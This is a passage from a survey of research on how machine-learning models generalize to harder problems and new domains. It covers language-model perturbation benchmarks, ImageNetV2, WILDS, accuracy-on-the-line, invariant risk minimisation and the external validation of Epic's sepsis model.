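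Ten third-grade questions cannot teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the model is not extrapolating from easy problems to hard ones, because its pretraining data probably included college science. The researchers also could not rule out that this data included the test questions.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition maths problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Using only problems from levels 1 to 3, they trained generators, which write solutions, and reward models, which score each step. With one attempt per problem, the generators' accuracy across all levels was 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points lower than that of generators fine-tuned on every level.

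Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its score from the reward model. This beat a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on hard problems (levels 4 and 5) than on easy ones. They conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory exercises to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

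Training the generator with the reward model helped less on hard problems. After reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores, one generator's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. That means it solved about seven more of the roughly 260 hard problems. Most of the improvement was therefore on problems as difficult as the labelled data, even though this training included hard questions without their answers.

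### Why a later study found less transfer

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found only limited transfer in either direction. They took six sets of test questions and collected the answers that thousands of language models had given to each. From these they estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question, using a formula from educational testing:

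$$\Pr[\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches its ability, and a 12% chance if the question is two units harder. Researchers sorted each set of questions into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

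Gains were largest in neighbouring difficulty bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large enough, fine-tuning often made a model worse than before. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones. Models gained almost nothing in any bin on school science, but one of the two model families showed moderate transfer on grade-school maths.

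| Study | Source of the difficulty ratings | Levels | Easy training compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | mostly people | easy, medium, hard | training on hard data |
| Sun and colleagues | the problem set's own grades | 1–3 and 4–5 | training on all levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | answers from thousands of models | ten bins | no fine-tuning |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the use of human difficulty ratings and the small number of difficulty levels. Human ratings barely match difficulty for models. The strongest correlation, between answer length and difficulty in competition maths, was 0.56, and many were near zero or negative. A set that people call hard may therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model. With only two or three broad levels, most test questions are also fairly close to the training data. However, human ratings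 can't be the whole explanation, because Hase's group got similar results with their one model-based measure.

The last column of the table probably matters as much. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right before fine-tuning and 42% afterwards, whether it trains on easy or hard examples. Training on easy examples has then recovered 100% of the gap, but the gain is only two points. This would count as strong transfer by one study's measure and almost none by the other's. The starting models differed too. Llama 2 was a base model with no training in answering questions, so any examples could help it a lot, while Kordi's group started from models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of the group's bins were also small. The smallest dataset had about 76 questions per bin, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of almost 6 points.

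More recent work suggests that the training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances of a task improved accuracy on harder ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best. But the training barely helped, and sometimes hurt, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) covers distillation, in which one model learns from another. Models trained on grade-school problems and models trained on very hard ones had final scores less than two points apart, and training on a mixture of difficulties generally did better than either.

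### Altered versions of familiar problems

Another way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to keep the rule and change the details of the problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than they typically were on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

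GSM-Symbolic also added irrelevant clauses to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the clause usually didn't help. The models seem to use a heuristic that turns every number in the text into a step of the calculation, which works on ordinary school problems because they rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

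Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, show that the results on problems with new names and numbers only weakly support this. They retested 20 of the models and accounted for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain the change in four of the eight.

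The remaining failures had different causes. One small model, phi-2, no longer had a significant drop when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably struggled with calculation. Only two models seemed to depend purely on patterns from their training data. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, so the kiwi result still holds for the models of 2024. A non-significant drop also does not prove that a model was unaffected, since all the versions come from only 100 problems.

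Counterfactual tasks go further by changing a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) describes an example that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-4, in which 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. A model that has learned to carry digits in general only needs to carry at nine instead of ten. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when models trained with reinforcement learning had to reason from counterfactual rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The models' written reasoning indicated that they had fallen back on the real-world rules.

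### How newer models do

Those scores are now out of date. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on the same 100 problems, all released after most of the models in the original study. With irrelevant sentences added, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 95%, on a scale that gives larger changes more weight. Their scores on the unaltered problems were 98% and 94%. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 68%.

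All four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise. Three of them, including the two strongest, flagged the problem in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise did the arithmetic anyway. Golsefid's prompt asked for a final number, which may have contributed to this. Still, a model that computes correctly whenever a question makes sense may still apply a rule where it no longer holds.

How well models from 2026 handle altered problems depends on the type of change. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition maths problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told each model how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many prompts, and the average accuracy of models with public weights fell by up to 54%. The problems came from contests held in 2024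 and 2025, so a model could have unscrambled a problem and then reproduced a solution from its training data.

Ordinary typing errors can still lower a language model's accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 97% of 100 GSM8K problems with clean text, 93% with simulated keyboard slips and 82% with another kind of typo. Across four tasks, keyboard slips reduced the model's accuracy more when it reasoned at length before answering.

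The largest drops come from problems that resemble a famous one but have a different answer. The nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* solved 84.9% of real riddles but only 50.7% of riddles altered to remove the trick, so that the literal answer was right. They responded to about half of the altered riddles as if there were still a trick. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on classic probability puzzles and an average decline of over 20% on disguised versions with the same structure. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant should switch doors. One question altered the problem so that the contestant should stay, but several models still answered "switch".

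In these tests, the models use resemblance to a known problem as a cue. The cue is usually reliable, since most questions that look like the Monty Hall problem really are versions of it. The weakness varies by model. Average accuracy over all the riddle conditions ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the probability tests the models that did not reason step by step did worst. Developers have since released models stronger than all of these.

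### What the proofs of 2026 add

The solution to an open problem cannot have been in any training set, because nobody had found it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports that he found it with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

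*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (December 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a lucky search might find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than in recent human work.

Language models can therefore do more than repeat solutions they have seen. They may only be combining known techniques in new ways, but that also describes much human mathematics. Extrapolating to new combinations is also something many of the small networks failed to do.

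The proofs provide much less evidence about supervised learning, because the systems behind them also use reinforcement learning, search through many attempts, and proof checkers that reject mistakes. If a system finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a checker can identify it, and the other 999 attempts only use up computing time. A pneumonia classifier that was right once in a thousand scans would be useless, because the hospital would have no checker to identify the correct answer. The voting experiments on competition maths had a weaker form of the same advantage, since a reward model can help select a good solution from a generator that usually fails.

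### Fixing what counts as new

According to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026), Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. With that cutoff, it would be clear in advance what the model could have seen, and the training domain would be separate from the new one. The right answer is already known, so marking is much easier than for an open problem.

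*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that hiding names is an unreliable way to stop a modern model from relying on memory. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time when the text named everything and 48% when arbitrary labels replaced the names, where guessing would give 50%. But it stayed at 100% on relativity, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Names also helped with the invented episodes, so the drop without them is not due only to a loss of remembered history.

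A cut-off date works only if no later text leaks into the training data, for example through a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model trained on text up to 1913, and a set of 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025 for checking such models. If a model can answer questions about events after its cut-off, later text has probably leaked in. Correct answers about earlier events are less informative than they seem, because they could also come from a modern account.

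Another check is whether a model predicts text about events after its cut-off less well than text about earlier events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies this to a model of Classical Chinese, using histories compiled after 1840 that narrate events year by year. On a measure where general-purpose models with no cut-off score about 1, several models of older text scored 1.09 or more, meaning that they predicted the later years less well. One of these had trained on a collection that contained the test history itself, so a higher score does not prove that the training data excluded text from after the cut-off.

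Researchers can also create a cut-off by leaving something out of a small training set. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests whether networks trained on arithmetic with positive single digits can extend it to zero. They could not, with or without pretraining on language, although the pretrained networks needed about half as many examples of zero as the others to reach the same accuracy. The networks used the 2019 GPT-2 design, so their failure is weak evidence about much larger models.

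The 1911 test would also be limited by the amount of training data, because far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern language model. A failure might therefore reflect too little data rather than an inability to generalise beyond it. A success would be easier to interpret than a failure, provided the leak checks were convincing and the question did not hint at the answer. For example, asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime would give away the central idea.

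## Benchmarks that test models on new domains

A benchmark is a shared dataset with fixed rules for training, testing and scoring, so that different teams' results can be compared. Benchmarks of natural shifts use real data and record the source of each example, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Their builders can then keep whole sources out of the training set. This makes it much clearer which inputs are new to the model, something that is hard to establish for language models.

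### Collecting the same test set twice

Accuracy can fall a long way even when the new data closely resembles the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a second test set for the photograph collection ImageNet, by repeating the original procedure. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 of the pictures that passed.

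Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. The best model of the time dropped from 83% to 72%, which undid about five years of progress. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the distributions they come from. Then

$$\hat R_S-\hat R_{S'}=(\hat R_S-R_D)+(R_D-R_{D'})+(R_{D'}-\hat R_{S'}).$$

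The last part of the drop is chance in the choice of new pictures, which with 10,000 pictures is only about one point either way. The first part comes from reusing the old test set. Researchers had spent almost a decade keeping whatever scored well on it, so some of the progress might have been specific to its pictures. But the latest models lost slightly less than the older ones, when they should have lost the most if reuse were the cause. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

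The remaining part is a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. A slight difference in how the workers filtered pictures was therefore enough to lower accuracy by 11 points.

### Hospitals, cameras and regions

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, covers larger shifts that occur when people use models. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat the training data as a mixture of domains,

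$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ its share. The test data is a mixture with different shares. In some of the datasets, the test domains have a share of zero in training, so the model has never seen them. In others the model has seen every domain, but some were rare, and the score is its accuracy on the worst one.

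Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which the shift lowered accuracy substantially, mattered to people who work in the field, and seemed possible to deal with, for example because the training data covers several labelled domains. One dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, with some cameras kept for testing. In another, models classify land use in satellite images. A standard model correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

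The Camelyon17 dataset has 455,954 small patches of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the model predicts whether each patch contains tumour. It is trained on patches from some of the hospitals and tested on patches from a different one. The shift between training and test data comes largely from differences in how the hospitals stain and scan their slides.

### Accuracy on the line

All the models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, but their ranking hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of domains, they trained many models on the first and plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on held-out data from the training domain on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on held-out data from the new domain on the vertical axis.

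Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $a$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The models lay close to a straight line on this scale for many pairs of domains. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new-domain accuracy that the line explains.

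| Training domain | New domain | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
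| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same domain moved it along the line but not off it. The older guarantees based on the distance between domains do not predict this, because here the two accuracies could be far apart and one still predicted the other. (Agreement between models can follow a similar line, which is the basis of one way to estimate accuracy without labels.)

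Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which the line must appear. Two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(z)$, where $z=\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. In the new domain the centre becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Putting these into the same formula gives

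$$z'=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term is only of order $1/\sqrt d$. Dropping it leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier that is 97.7% accurate in the training domain will be 91.9% accurate in the new one, and one that is 84.1% accurate will fall to 75.8%. The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, which is reasonable for a re-collected test set but not for a new domain that reverses a cue the models rely on.

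Where the line holds, it helps in choosing a model, because the model that does best in the training domain will probably do best, or nearly best, in the new one. It is less helpful for choosing between models with similar scores, because their order can change even when $R^2$ is 0.99 across models of very different quality. For example, the model that ranked first on the original ImageNet test came third on ImageNetV2, and the one that ranked fourth came first. Finding the slope of the line also requires some labels from the new domain.

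A model's place on the line is also little evidence of whether it has learned the underlying rule. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by its resemblance to stored examples, work very differently from modern networks but lie on the same line, so we can't infer from a model's place which kind of solution it has found. A heuristic whose cue survives the shift raises accuracy in both domains, as learning the rule would.

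Pretraining can change the line that relates a model's accuracy on the original data to its accuracy on new data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on wildlife photographs followed a different line from networks trained on those photographs alone, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles. Pretraining made no such difference for satellite images. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on its re-collected versions than networks trained on it, but they still lost some. So part of the usual drop seems to come from fitting the quirks of CIFAR-10, and part from the new pictures being harder for networks, although people do about equally well on the old and new pictures.

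### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital has no linear relationship with accuracy at the training hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, greatly reduced the spread but did not remove it. A possible cause is that patches from one slide look much alike, so even a huge test set contains few independent cases. When the researchers imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, results in the new domain became more erratic.

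Some artificial corruptions also weaken the linear relationship. With ordinary Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. The Gaussian model above predicts this, since it produces a line only if the shift rescales the spread of the data without changing its shape.

In these cases accuracy in the training domain is a poor guide. It can also be a misleading one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show how wrong labels can make the correlation negative. They consider a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few signal features, which fix the label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose that the classifier gives weight to $k$ of these, and that three conditions hold:

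1. Each of the $k$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. The shift pushes against the weights on average, lowering the score by at least $\gamma$ per unit of nuisance weight.
3. Before the shift, no input in the class has a score above $C$, where $C\le\tau\gamma k$. (A positive score means that the classifier assigns the input to the class.)

If the shift in each feature varies independently, with a spread of at most about $\sigma$, then an input that the classifier got right before the shift is wrong after it with probability at least

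$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

Each nuisance weight adds a small shift in the same direction. The total shift grows in proportion to $k$, while chance variation grows only with $\sqrt k$. With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=2$, the bound is 36% for 10 nuisance features and 98% for 40.

A model that memorises wrong labels has to use irrelevant features, because the signal features predict the correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues prove this link only for a worked example, so their theorem is about a classifier that already has the bad weights. Their simulations fit this explanation: when some labels were wrong, more training data raised accuracy in the training domain but lowered it in the new one, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

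The same reversal occurred in trained networks. In one experiment, more than 400 networks learned to classify satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature. When the labels were correct, networks that did better in the training domain also did better in the new one. When label noise was added at a rate of 0.5 and the networks memorised every label, those that did better in the training domain did worse in the new one. The correlation became positive again, though weaker, for networks that stopped training early or were too constrained to memorise everything. Few real datasets can have a noise rate as high as 0.5. Still, the labels in the pneumonia study came from software that reads radiologists' reports, so some error is normal even in data where choosing the wrong model would do harm.

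*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports negative correlations on real data as well, and warns against the common practice of choosing models by their accuracy in the training domain.

### Whether a straight line is good news

Many researchers took the line as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that the line mostly reflects the choice of test domains. If camels also stand on sand in the new domain, models that rely on the sand score higher in both domains. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line.

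Such a benchmark would not reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue if the new domain contains the same cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Many of the positive scans showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would also score well on scans from a second hospital that X-rays its patients after treatment, but it could miss patients without a tube, who need it most. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticises existing test sets, including the satellite images in WILDS, where the test images were taken several years after the training images but do not reverse a correlation that held in training.

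A second paper from 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looks for such patients inside the test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used a search procedure to pick a subset of examples on which models that did better in the training domain did worse. They checked each subset on models not used in the search.

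For chest X-rays, accuracy on the full test set correlated at 0.86 across models with accuracy in the training domain, but on a selected subset with 77% of the scans the correlation was −0.60. Subsets with a negative correlation also covered about a quarter of the patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and two-fifths from another, but only 6% of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. In the wildlife photographs selected for the negative subset, the animals tended to be half hidden or the pictures came from infrared cameras, while the excluded photographs showed animals in the centre in daylight.

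A search for bad examples will tend to find some, and wrong labels could explain part of the result, since a better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the most often misclassified examples showed a correlation near zero. This is evidence against wrong labels being the main cause, but it does not rule that out, because the group also includes scans that are correctly labelled but hard to classify. The finding is most useful as a warning that a hospital could switch to a model with better average accuracy and do worse for a large and identifiable group of patients.

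A benchmark whose natural shift leaves spurious cues intact can fairly be called "misspecified" if it is supposed to reveal whether models rely on those cues. But it may be the right test for someone who only wants to know how accurate a model will be at hospitals like those in the benchmark.

### Learning what stays constant

Training on several domains at once might reveal that a cue is unreliable if the cue works differently in each. Suppose a model must classify coloured handwritten digits as low or high. Their shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour indicates it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data will still rely on colour, because it is right more often than shape. In a new domain where colour is right only 10% of the time, that model will score 10%, while one that used shape would score 75%.

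The invariance principle is to rely only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues turned it into a training objective in 2019, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The model has two parts, a representation $g$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that turns them into an answer. With $R_d$ for the expected loss in domain $d$, the objective is

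$$\min_{g,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ g)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ g)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

The same classifier must be the best possible one in each domain. Colour fails this condition because its best score, the logarithm of the odds that it predicts the label correctly, is $\log 9\approx2.2$ in the first domain and $\log 4\approx1.4$ in the second. Shape meets the condition because its best score is $\log 3\approx1.1$ in both.

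The condition is too hard to enforce exactly, so in practice $g$ outputs a score directly and training adds a penalty:

$$\min_g\ \sum_d\left[R_d(g)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(s\,g)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative is zero if scaling the scores up or down would not improve the results in any domain. $\lambda$ sets how much weight this gets relative to ordinary accuracy.

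The method can fail when a network memorises its training data, because the loss is then almost zero in every training domain and the penalty almost vanishes, whatever cues the network uses. The penalty also doesn't discourage the use of a cue that is equally reliable in all the training domains. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a hardness result for the number of training domains needed to achieve a small error in new ones. They attribute the weak benchmark results of specialised methods to a shortage of training domains. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that, on coloured digits, many methods found features that were invariant across the training domains but not in the new one. On Camelyon17, it reports that the features became more invariant everywhere, including at the new hospital,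 but less informative at that hospital.

### Special methods against plain training

By 2020 there were many such methods, and most of the papers proposing them reported gains, but they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The way settings are chosen matters a great deal, because a team that tunes its method on the test domain uses labels it would not have in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the methods under the same conditions in a testbed called DomainBed. It has seven datasets, and each domain is held out in turn for testing. Every method gets the same search over settings under each of three selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

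The baseline was plain training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data from all the training domains. With a modern network and careful tuning, it matched or beat the special methods on average. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists accuracies of 77.5% for plain training, 78.5% for IRM and 78.8% for the best of the other methods listed. These differences are close to the variation between runs.

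More recent figures from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) show a similar pattern. They are percentage accuracies on unseen domains.

| Method | Network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
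| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 61.9 |
| Plain training | DeiT-S/16 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |

OfficeHome and DomainNet contain objects in different visual styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from different places. SAGM, which searches for weights around which the loss stays low, gains about two points. Using a small transformer with ordinary training instead gains the same, although it does worse on the wildlife photographs. IRM scores much lower. The scores are also low in absolute terms, with fewer than half the wildlife photographs classified correctly.

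Some methods beat plain training fairly reliably. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports this for ensembles, which combine the predictions of many networks, and for averaging the networks' weights. Its versions combine 18 networks, so they take much more compute to train. Neither method searches for invariant features, so their success only weakly supports the invariance principle.

A method's advantage can also depend on the rest of the training procedure. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method for learning causal features beat all its rivals by an average of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when most of the network was frozen. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for plain training and 95.2% for IRM. This result covers only one unseen domain, the easiest of the four, so no method had much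 room to outperform the others. But most users would train the whole network, and the paper provides no evidence that the method would help them.

The largest recent comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare plain training with eight special methods. They conclude that the special methods offer only marginal gains. That conclusion fits their results for judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but it fits less well on other tasks. The best method was five points ahead of plain training at recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens from video, sound and motion, and eight points ahead at diagnosing faults in motors, where it scored 78.2%.

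It is hard to know which method to pick, because the one that did best in the kitchens with video and sound came last on the motors, below plain training. When Dong and colleagues trained a model directly on data from the new domain, it scored 99.9% on the motors. The motor task is therefore easy with the right data, but the best special method closed less than a third of the gap between plain training and that score.

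There is more reason to use special methods when a spurious feature is known to be strong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that they significantly outperformed plain training on clinical data only when the spurious link was extreme, and even then they did poorly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, are more positive. They had most success with methods that examine what a trained network relies on and then correct the network. The best of these adds edited images to the training set, each changed just enough to alter the network's answer. But many of the methods need someone to mark which examples contain the spurious feature. Tuning was also unreliable, because the validation data had so few examples in which that feature did not match the label.

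### A few familiar domains

The datasets in these comparisons contain very few domains. PACS and VLCS have four each and Camelyon17 has five, so a method's score on unseen domains is an average over a handful of cases. Camelyon17's test hospital supplies many thousands of patches, which make the accuracy there precise, but it is still only one new hospital. (How many domains a test needs is a separate question from how many examples.)

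When choosing domains for WILDS, Koh and colleagues looked at data on policing, genomics and driving, among other things, and left out shifts that did not lower accuracy appreciably. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to stimulate better methods, but it means that researchers cannot use WILDS to estimate how often a move to a new domain lowers accuracy.

Different benchmarks favour different methods. *OoD Bench* (2022) sorts benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominates, and finds that methods strong on one kind are limited on the other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, report that the best methods on one benchmark often do badly on another. They advise choosing a method that does well on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This is good advice for people who know how their new domain differs from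 the old one, but many are still trying to find that out.

Researchers have also reused the same domains for years. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests its method on five datasets published between 2013 and 2019. Recht and colleagues found little harm from reuse on ImageNet, but they tested models on new pictures of the same kind. A method that researchers keep because it works on the sketches in PACS may work because of something about those sketches, and testing it on similar new sketches would not reveal this.

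As with language models, we can't be sure that these domains are new to a pretrained model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that large models of images and text may have trained on the public test sets.

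## External validation in medicine and the sciences

External validation tests a finished model on labelled data from a place, time or population that its developers did not use. Someone usually wants to use the model in that setting, so the shift is realistic. But a new hospital can differ from the original in many ways at once, so if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell why.

Most medical studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient with the condition than for a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

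### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's data into a probability. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

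Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught.

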